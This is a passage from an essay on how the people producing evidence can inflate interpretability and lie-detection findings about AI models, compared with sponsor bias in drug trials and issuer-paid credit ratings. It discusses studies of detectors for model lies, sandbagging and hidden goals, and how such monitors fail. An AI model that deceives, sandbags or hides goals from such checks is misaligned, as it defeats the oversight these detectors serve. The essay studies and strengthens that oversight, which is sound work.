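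This can distort the findings even if nobody cheats. Suppose a worthless probe has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. A team that tries 20 independent versions has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass. If the team was hoping for a pass, it may not look hard for the flaw.

### One probe and two true claims

The threshold is the easiest of these choices to illustrate. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 100 of which are lies, and a developer runs one probe on every answer at two thresholds.

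| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Honest answers flagged, out of 9,900 | 495 | about 50 |
| Share of lies caught | 90% | 60% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | about 55% |
| Share of all answers classified correctly | 95% | 99.1% |

The probe catches 90% of lies only at the lower threshold, and most of its flags are correct only at the higher one. A reader who saw both claims without the thresholds would think the probe was much better than it is. The accuracy of 99.1% is no more informative, since a probe that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

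The choice of test data can make the same probe look even better. If the developer tested it on 5,000 lies and 5,000 honest answers, the lower threshold would catch 4,500 lies and flag 250 honest answers. The developer could then truthfully report that, at the same threshold, the probe caught 90% of lies and about 95% of its flags were correct. But the second figure would not hold in ordinary use, where lies are rare.

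People with different interests would prefer different settings. A company selling the probe as a safeguard might advertise the 90%. A company that wanted to show that its model rarely lies could report the 110 suspicious answers found at the higher threshold, while an auditor hoping for more work could report the 585 found at the lower one.

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, which measures only how well a detector ranks lies above honest answers. But anyone who uses the detector has to choose a threshold eventually. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, reports that the organisers' own text-reading detector had an average AUROC of 0.961 on the contest's easier data. That looks almost perfect, but the detector's balanced accuracy there was 0.821. The organisers switched the ranking from balanced accuracy to AUROC after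 three weeks.

The error that Cooney and colleagues found in a published probe also involved a threshold. According to the probe's paper, the threshold came from each honest answer's average score, but the code pooled the scores of individual words from all the answers. This small difference inflated the probe's detection rate. The probe's creators had warned that the threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter how many lies the probe caught.

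### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. In its example, a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing, processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network passes on some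 information about the words it receives. But this success doesn't show that the network computed the sentiment.

Sparse autoencoders can produce the same illusion. Researchers usually score a feature's label by whether a language model can use it to tell which words activated the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. In many settings, features from the random copies scored similarly to those from the trained models. As a check, they fed a trained model random numbers in place of words, and the scores fell almost to chance.

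The features themselves did differ. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as features for abstract concepts would, while those in the random copies mostly responded to only one or a few words. So the autoencoders did pick up something the models had learned, but the usual scores didn't measure it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues confirmed the problem in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026). First, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check which ones an autoencoder recovered. Four leading designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Then they trained autoencoders on real models while holding some components at or near random values. These scored about the same as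 fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 versus 0.72).

A developer could therefore publish thousands of well-labelled features with good scores without showing that they are the concepts its model uses. Steering evidence, such as OpenAI's for the "toxic persona" feature, is stronger because it shows that a direction changes behaviour, whatever its label. But the editing scores suggest that even a partly random dictionary can contain directions that change behaviour.

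### Google DeepMind's negative results

Another way to test a method is to use it for a practical task and compare it with something simpler. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with sparse autoencoders on the company's open model Gemma 2 9B. The task was to detect requests for harmful help, including those disguised with a jailbreak. The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

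An ordinary probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. One using about 20 features did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

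The autoencoders did help in one respect, by showing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the ordinary probe, since it could otherwise have learned to detect brackets. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour.

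The choice of comparison matters because researchers can fool themselves even without a commercial motive. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods matched sparse autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had at first looked promising. They admit in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results "initially tricked" them, and that the improvements disappeared when they looked hard for a strong alternative. They had wanted the autoencoders to perform better, and a company that had built a product on the method would have had even less reason to keep looking.

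Google DeepMind had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders but still published its negative result about them. An interest in the outcome makes a convenient finding more likely but doesn't guarantee one. However, the result concerned a research method, and a company loses less by criticising a method than by reporting that a model it sells is deceptive.

### Lies that may not be lies

Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a widely used collection of honest and dishonest answers from open models. In one part, as Goyal and colleagues describe it, an answer counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Other parts include models that deny knowing something when a user has stated a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues report that two leading kinds of detector, one based on activations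 and one on word probabilities, did no better than chance on Liars' Bench in many settings.

However, some of the labels may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had an AI model re-examine the answers that Llama 3.3 gave to multiple-choice questions from users who had stated a harmful purpose. The reviewing model disagreed with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels, partly because the questions came from a test whose answer key seemed to contain many errors. A detector could therefore score poorly because it failed or because the labels were wrong. Anyone who dislikes a result can blame the labels, and a team that corrects only the labels that hurt its detector will raise the detector's score.

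Later work has found the same difficulty. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from open models and had GPT-5 recheck the labels, which changed about a quarter of them. They then trained models to say whether they had just lied, without using activations. The AUROC was 0.95 on kinds of lie covered in training but only 0.70–0.75 on new kinds. A developer that tested such a detector only on familiar kinds of lie could truthfully report an AUROC of 0.95.

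A detector can also learn something unrelated to lying. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested detectors that look for sandbagging in a model's text. The detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, so they caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive examples came from different models, but 2% when they came from the same one.

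The best recent answer to these negative results is the October 2026 study by Hollinsworth and colleagues. Their more broadly trained probes could distinguish one model's lies from another's honest denials even when the text contained no clues. But in EleutherAI's contest, the organisers' standard probes mostly scored close to chance on the harder data. All five simple probes that EleutherAI tested ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

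### Contradictory explanations of one model

Researchers have more discretion when explaining how a model does something than when only detecting that it does. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much this discretion could affect the technical documents that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The study used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and the simple task of finishing a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with the right name.

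Mahale ran software that searches for a circuit, the set of internal connections responsible for a behaviour. Seven kinds of setting varied, including how the software disables the rest of the network and how it scores the result, and every option came from published work. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about which layers did the work and how many components took part. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. If *N* is the number of statements and *n*ᵢ the number of identical statements of type *i*, the chance that two analysts with different settings would disagree is

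*F* = 1 − Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1).

The chance of disagreement between analysts was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common, from 28.5%, attributed it to late layers. The chance of disagreement was still 59.4% when all analysts scored circuits the same way. It was 27% even when the statements omitted circuit size and the comparison held size fixed.

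Independent analysts might therefore contradict each other in good faith, while a developer could pick the explanation it preferred and defend every setting used to produce it. The circuits contained real information, because they agreed more often than random circuits of the same size. The study covers only one small model and one task, and nobody knows whether explanations of frontier models are equally unstable.

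Better scoring may be hard to find. Geng, Zhang and Ye (2026) show in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that the standard test of a circuit can give the higher score to the worse of two circuits of equal size, because disabling everything outside the circuit changes the conditions in which its parts work.

Outsiders can't try the other settings on closed models. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model seemed to choose "rabbit" at the line break, before writing the second line. Changing the relevant features altered the rhyme only when the change was made at that point. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested the idea on four small open models. The intervention again worked at only one place, but this was next to the rhyme instead of at the line break, as one would expect if the models were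 improvising.

Anthropic hadn't documented how strongly it steered the model. In Jacopin's experiments, the best steering strength varied from 1 to 25, and replacing one injected feature with another changed the effect from 3.5 times the starting probability to 33,860 times. Jacopin doesn't claim to have refuted Anthropic, which used a far larger model and a different method of finding features. Other researchers have reported rhyme planning in open models and argue that it emerges with scale. But an outsider would need details like the steering strength to judge how much Anthropic's result depended on its researchers' choices.

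### Evidence that cannot support a verdict

Sceptics conclude that interpretability findings cannot yet support a verdict that a model is safe, whether they come from a developer or an independent auditor. Nanda (2025) comes close to this view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, despite leading interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Writing in a personal capacity, Nanda doubts that current approaches, "with interpretability or otherwise", will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate superintelligent systems.

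Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The strong hope is that a detector could support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has a certain goal", on which a safety verdict might depend. They consider this hope well out of reach. After extensive tuning, their best detector that read activations from a single layer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on one of the more capable open models, which had been instructed to lie. Newer probes do better, but nobody has tested them on a capable model that developed a hidden goal without researchers planting it, because no one has a confirmed example.

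The weak hope is that detectors can add to other evidence, and Nanda likewise recommends interpretability as one layer in a set of defences. The probe in the invented example shows how this works. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a lie after a flag = odds before × (chance of a flag if it is a lie / chance of a flag if it is honest).

At the lower threshold, a flag raises the odds that an answer is a lie from 1:99 to 18:99, or from a probability of 1% to 15%. That is far too low to conclude that the model lied, but it is a good reason to look at the answer more closely. If a second method of equal strength also flagged the answer, and the two methods made their mistakes independently, the probability would reach 77%. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably share many mistakes, so it would be better to pair a probe with a reading of the model's chain of thought.

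This reply answers the sceptics only if the producer presents the finding as one piece of evidence and the method's error rate is known. A producer can understate that rate through any of the seven choices.

### Remedies that work for any producer

Several safeguards reduce this discretion, and they apply equally to developers, contractors, auditors and government institutes.

A team can preregister a study by writing down its analysis plan before it sees the results. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) did this in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, a study of why language models write a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the steering direction and the standard for success, then froze these choices and tested them on 2,253 new cases. Of 29 preregistered checks, 23 passed, and they reported the six that failed. On one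 task, the intervention reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama 3.3 but almost none in Phi-4, although they had located the source of the errors equally well in both. If they had chosen their models after seeing the results, they could have left out Phi-4 and reported a simple success. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a preregistered study of the geometry of autoencoder features, reported the opposite of what it had predicted.

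Preregistration suits checking claims better than discovery, because researchers can't plan for findings they don't expect. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that it still allows exploration and makes clear which results came from it. AI publication venues don't require preregistration, according to *Reproducibility* (2025). A plan also needs a date that outsiders can trust. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a study outside interpretability, fixed its plan in a private repository and acknowledges that no independent party recorded the time. A developer could solve this by filing its plan with an outsider. If the plans were public, as with trial registration in medicine, readers could also see which studies never produced a published result.

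Control tests check whether a method gives the same result even when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating an analysis on randomised versions of the network. If the real network beats all of 20 random ones, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Some controls need very little extra work, such as shuffling the labels on activations the team has already saved. A control can overturn a finding. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which describes an automated reviewer of interpretability research, gives the example of a circuit that an AI research agent presented as important. Disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random parts of the model.

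Shared code lets other people find errors like the one in the threshold calculation. A developer can publish its analysis code, including layers, steering strengths and thresholds, without releasing the model's weights. Outsiders would still have to trust that the developer ran that code on the closed model.

Hidden test cases prevent a team from adjusting its method until it passes. In one contest to detect deception, teams could submit a new detector every half hour, and two EleutherAI researchers and their AI agents built about 290 versions of theirs in a month. Near the end, EleutherAI found that two versions could have almost the same public score but behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception. The organisers had reserved a secret set of cases for the final ranking.

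An auditor could use the same approach on a closed model without receiving its weights. The developer would commit to a probe and a threshold. The auditor would then supply new cases, including unfamiliar kinds of lie and a realistic proportion of honest answers, and compare the probe's scores with labels the developer had not seen. The developer would know the cases after the test, so the auditor would need new ones for the next model.

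## Evidence from drug trials paid for by manufacturers

Drug companies, like AI developers, produce much of the evidence about their own products. A clinical trial assigns patients at random to the drug, a placebo or a rival drug. Most published reports name the funder, and trials of similar drugs tend to have similar designs, so researchers can sort the trials by funder and compare the results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021) reports that researchers have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s. Researchers also benefit because rival companies often test the same pair of drugs and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds records of trials that never appeared in a journal. Drug trials are therefore probably the best-measured case of companies studying their own products.

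### A gap that quality checks miss

The standard summary is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh and colleagues last updated in 2017. It draws on 75 papers that compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in every 100 independent trials found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). For harmful side effects, the reviewers had only four papers and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

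Poor research methods do not seem to explain the gap. The Cochrane reviewers compared the trials on standard checks, such as whether they assigned treatments at random and whether too many patients dropped out. Sponsored trials did no worse on these checks, and did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which drug). The reviewers concluded that industry bias exists and that the standard checks cannot account for it.

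One likely reason is that these checks cover one report at a time. A company can run an excellent trial against a weak rival, or run three excellent trials and publish only the best result, and the published report will pass. An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a developer's published probe could still have missed the same kinds of bias.

The review's searches ended in February 2015, but later evidence is similar. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (2023) reports favourable results in 92% of 303 trials funded by industry alone and in about 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. It doesn't show how trials without industry money compare. COMFIT, a larger project, has assembled data on about 4,900 trials. An abstract for the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing, gives a preliminary ratio of 0.90 from part of this data.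 By the usual convention, a ratio below 1 means that commercially funded trials reported larger benefits.

Not everyone accepts that funding causes the difference. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues that nobody has identified a clear mechanism and that industry influence should not count as a distinct form of bias. The difference could also arise because companies pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to believe in. To test this explanation, researchers need to compare trials of the same drugs under different funders.

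### The same two drugs under different sponsors

Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and later paid for trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) makes this kind of comparison across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

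Trials of another antidepressant, paroxetine, show how the method works. When the manufacturer was involved, an average of 47% of patients on paroxetine responded to treatment, compared with 31% on placebo. When it was not involved, the figures were 25% and 23%. The difference that goes with sponsorship is therefore

(47 − 31) − (25 − 23) = 14 percentage points.

To combine all the drugs, Oostrom estimated the equation

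*y* = α + β × *Sponsor* + γ*X* + *G* + ε.

Here *y* is how much better a drug did than the placebo, or than the least effective drug if the trial had no placebo. *Sponsor* is 1 if the drug's manufacturer or marketer was involved in the trial and 0 otherwise. *X* covers the year and the rating scale, and ε is the remaining error. *G* gives each drug a separate baseline for each comparison treatment, so β is estimated only by comparing trials that tested the same drug against the same treatment. This means β can't simply reflect companies backing better drugs.

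The estimated effect of sponsorship, β, was 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage of a drug in these trials (0.35). The manufacturer's involvement also raised a drug's chance of being the most effective in its trial by 28 percentage points, from a base of 39%. Companies tend to fund trials when a drug is new and results may be unusually good, but the effect was only about 15% smaller among trials run after the drug's approval. Antidepressants account for most of the result, and there were too few data to establish an effect for antipsychotics alone.

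The effect was 39% when company-funded trials were compared with trials that had no company funding, and 83% among company-funded trials only, presumably because each company was trying to make a different drug look good. A rival's trial is therefore a poor neutral benchmark, and the same may be true of AI developers' tests of each other's models.

### Choosing the comparison

A company can make its drug look better by testing it against a weak alternative. Oostrom found that sponsors tended to do this, which inflates the gap between sponsored and independent trials in studies that don't hold the alternative fixed.

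A company can also put a strong competing drug at a disadvantage in a trial. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotics with one another. Two physicians read the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, with the drugs' names and doses masked, and judged that 27 favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs therefore often reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had paid.

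Heres and colleagues found several possible reasons in the trial designs. Some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg of risperidone a day, although doses above 8 mg increased side effects without working any better. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, which excluded its most effective dose, 20 mg. Few reports stated whether the trial had excluded patients who had already failed to respond to the older of the two drugs.

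Heres and colleagues called their explanation speculative, since nobody had rerun the trials with fairer designs. Oostrom's results give some reason to doubt that explanation. The sponsorship effect was about as large among trials that used the same drugs at the same dose. All the measured features of trial design together explained about 4% of the effect, although the margin of error was wide enough to include 45%.

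Choosing a baseline in interpretability is much like choosing the dose of a rival drug in a trial. Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders looked unimpressive only because the team compared them with a well-made ordinary probe. A developer can also compare a new model with whichever earlier model makes it look safest. For drug trials, Heres and colleagues suggested asking the rival manufacturer to recommend a dose for its own drug. Similarly, interpretability researchers who favour the simpler method could tune it before the comparison.

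### Switched outcomes and missing trials

A drug company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application to sell a drug. It states in advance exactly how it will collect and analyse the data, and later submits the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the results. The FDA therefore has a record of what the company planned and found, whatever the company later published.

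*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these files with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

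The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive. Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive. The average benefit over placebo also looked about a third larger in the journals, at 0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.31.

In the 11 trials that journals presented as positive, the drug had shown no significant benefit on the outcome the company had named in advance. The articles presented another result as if it were the main one, and nine of them left out the planned result. Oostrom used the same outcomes for every trial, so any advantage companies gained by switching outcomes would add to the effect she measured.

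Researchers can switch outcomes at least as easily in interpretability, for example by choosing which measure of a probe's accuracy to report. Turner and colleagues could identify the switches in drug trials because the FDA had the original plans, but outsiders usually have no such plan for a developer's study of its own model.

The missing trials had a larger effect. Oostrom found that favourable results made publication more likely mainly when the manufacturer was involved. Adding the unpublished trials she could find reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. Many more were probably missing, because her data contained results for only 23% of the antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. Depending on the assumptions made about the rest, selective publication would explain 50% to 90% of the effect. She treats these figures as rough, but selective publication is the kind of mechanism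 that Roig-Loscertales considers missing.

AI developers could also publish selectively, by reporting some steering experiments and omitting others. They may even have more opportunity to do so than drug companies. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, which limits how many a company can afford to run and discard, while one small team in the lie-detection contest built hundreds of versions of its detector in a month.

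Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the unfavourable trials or journals had rejected them. Responsibility for omitting an unfavourable interpretability finding from a system card would be easier to assign, because the developer publishes the card itself and no journal can reject it.

### Favourable wording

Sponsors can also influence how readers understand a result without changing any numbers. The Cochrane reviewers found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored trials than in others (a ratio of 0.83). *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* (2023) compared 25 industry-sponsored analyses, each combining trials of several drugs, with 25 matched analyses without industry sponsorship. All the sponsored analyses reached favourable conclusions, versus 80% of the others, but the measured benefits did not differ importantly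 between the two groups.

Wording may also help to explain a puzzling finding about antipsychotics. Stefan Leucht, one of Heres's co-authors, later studied a much larger collection of trials with Siafis and other colleagues. Their 2024 paper, *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs in schizophrenia biased?*, found that blinded trials did not favour the sponsor's drug on overall symptoms. The average difference was 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.04). Sponsors' drugs did slightly better on negative symptoms, such as social withdrawal, and on some side effects.

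The physicians in the 2006 study rated the conclusions of abstracts, whereas Leucht and colleagues pooled the measurements. A company could have written a favourable abstract by emphasising a real advantage in side effects, even if the two drugs worked equally well. The two studies included different trials, so this is only a possible explanation. But it suggests that readers may avoid some of the bias by going straight to the main measurement.

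Developers have the same freedom when they summarise their findings. In a system card, a developer could describe a probe that found no deception as evidence that the model is honest, although the probe might simply have missed it. This is the easiest of the four mechanisms for an outsider to catch, because the overstatement appears in the published text. METR's criticism of Anthropic's employee survey shows how much a careful reviewer can achieve when the developer supplies the questions and answers.

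### Registration and publicly funded trials

Public funding does not necessarily prevent inflated results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements, mainly for heart disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a government body, funded all of them. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

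Around 2000, researchers began to register their trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that required them to name the main outcome in advance. None of the earlier trials were registered before publication, and all the later ones were. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials might have looked successful, close to the earlier rate of 57%.

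Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the decline. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out tougher comparisons in the later trials as an explanation, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. Null results are also common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) reports that 33 of 120 of them found a significant benefit on the main outcome.

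Companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and the earlier reports often included no information about company support. Company involvement would probably make results more favourable, so it doesn't explain the decline, but it may have contributed to the earlier successes.

*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (2014) covers experiments on whether statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, protect animals from clogged arteries. The studies without industry sponsorship found larger benefits, although a higher share of the industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28). Academic researchers may want striking results to advance their careers, and independent AI auditors might also want striking results.

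Registration seems to have reduced the bias in company-funded trials. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to require that trials be registered before the first patient enrolled. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller after that date, and smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. Other transparency rules changed in the same years, so she could not isolate how much registration contributed.

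Turner returned to the FDA's files to see whether publication had improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). By the study's count, they had accurately reported 11% of the negative trials of the older drugs. The published results exaggerated the average benefit of the newer drugs by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older ones.

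Six of the newer negative trials never appeared in a journal. The other two appeared only in a combined analysis that handled dropouts differently from the original plan, which turned two statistically insignificant results into a significant one.

Enforcement was weak. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and led to a requirement to report results, but according to the 2022 follow-up, the government had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected. Many journals that required registration still published trials registered late or not at all. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues prefer a stronger arrangement called Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and makes a preliminary decision to publish before anyone knows the result. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, though few major medical journals did.

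### What interpretability lacks

All four mechanisms have counterparts in interpretability, but most of the conditions that let researchers measure them in medicine are missing.

| Condition | Antidepressant trials | Interpretability findings about a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed outcome | Usually the share of patients whose depression score falls by at least half in about eight weeks | No standard measure, and researchers dispute the labels |
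| Tests by people with other interests | Rival companies, universities and governments can test the same drugs | Only people whom the developer admits can test the model's internals |
| A complete list of studies | Companies register with the FDA the trials they will use to seek approval | The developer alone knows what it ran |
| Raw data in outside hands | FDA statisticians receive the data and check the results | No regulator routinely receives the activations or the analysis plan |

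Because these conditions are missing, nobody can calculate how much more often developers' interpretability findings are favourable than independent ones. Borrowing the figure of 1.27 from medicine would be a mistake. The bias in interpretability could be smaller, since developers have published unwelcome findings about their own models. It could also be larger, since antidepressant trials looked almost twice as successful in journals as in the FDA's files, even though they had an agreed outcome and a regulator that held the data.

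The absence of contradictory results would also be less reassuring in interpretability than in medicine. Heres and colleagues became suspicious because competing companies kept publishing opposite conclusions about the same drugs. If only one company can study a model's activations, its findings may go unchallenged because nobody else can produce conflicting ones.

A complete list of studies would probably be the easiest of the four missing conditions to supply, because it doesn't require researchers to agree on an outcome or the developer to release any weights. But the FDA's list is complete because a company that wants to sell a drug has to register its trials first. If a list of interpretability studies were voluntary, a developer could leave out the experiments it expected to go badly.

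The incentives differ too. The FDA suggests that companies present at least three statistically significant trials before it approves an antidepressant, so a single result can decide whether a drug reaches the market. Oostrom found a larger sponsorship effect for drugs with larger markets, although the favourable results may have increased sales. Interpretability findings have rarely had such large commercial consequences, which may be one reason developers have been willing to publish unflattering ones. If regulators or customers required a favourable interpretability result before a model could be sold, developers would have a much stronger reason to produce one.

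## Evidence from credit ratings paid for by issuers

The bias in drug trials arises when companies study their own products, so it is weak evidence about whether an outside firm would do better. Credit ratings are a closer comparison for independent auditors. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Their main grades run from AAA through AA, A and BBB down to D, for default. Under the issuer-pays model, the organisation selling a bond pays an agency to rate it, and investors see the rating for free. The issuer wants a high rating because it lowers the cost of borrowing, while investors want an accurate one.

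### How issuers shop for ratings

Until the early 1970s, rating agencies mostly charged investors. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that agencies switched to charging issuers at about the time cheap photocopying spread, which let investors share ratings without paying.

An issuer shops for ratings by approaching several agencies and publishing the most favourable result. Before the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, an issuer that disliked a preliminary rating could pay a small fee to end the contract, keep the rating secret and go to another agency, as Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) describe in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*

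Shopping for ratings can inflate the published ones even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency independently has a 20% chance of mistakenly overrating a certain weak bond. An issuer that tries three agencies then has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one inflated rating. If it publishes only that rating, investors won't know about the others.

Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds have less opportunity to shop for favorable ratings than issuers of complex products built from pools of loans. Moody's and S&P rate nearly all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, because they can use the company's public accounts. To rate the complex products, the agencies need information that the issuer can withhold. A closed AI model is similar, since auditors can't publish findings about activations that the developer hasn't shared.

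### The switch at Standard & Poor's

Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the gap between these dates as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. A general change in the riskiness of bonds should have affected both agencies' ratings, so a change in S&P's ratings relative to Moody's probably resulted from a change at S&P.

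When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved an issuer roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The increase appeared only among bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the agency or the issuer had more to gain.

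Ratings can rise without becoming less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studies the same period and reports that once agencies charged issuers, they became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. The paper suggests that a contract with the agency encourages an issuer to share private information. Charging issuers could therefore have both inflated ratings and improved the information behind them. A close relationship with a developer might likewise give an AI auditor both better evidence and a reason to interpret it favorably.

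Later research better separates these effects. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. In 2005, for example, Disney arranged to borrow up to $2.25 billion on such terms. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have cost up to about $225,000 a year. An agency concerned only with credit risk should ignore this difference in cost.

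When a downgrade would cost the borrower one standard deviation more, the agencies were 0.67 percentage points less likely to issue one in any quarter, a reduction of 26% from the average. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. It also held when Herpfer and Maturana compared different times within the life of the same loan, which makes it hard to attribute to the kind of company that chooses these loans.

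Moody's and S&P later reached large settlements with the US government over inflated ratings issued before the 2008 crisis, and both renewed their commitment to rating quality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements weakened the effect, which was largely stable from 2001 to 2016. The banks that made the loans charged extra interest where the conflict was greater, but investors who later bought the loans demanded less compensation for it. Inflated ratings therefore seem to have harmed the least informed investors most.

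### Adjustments beyond the agency's own model

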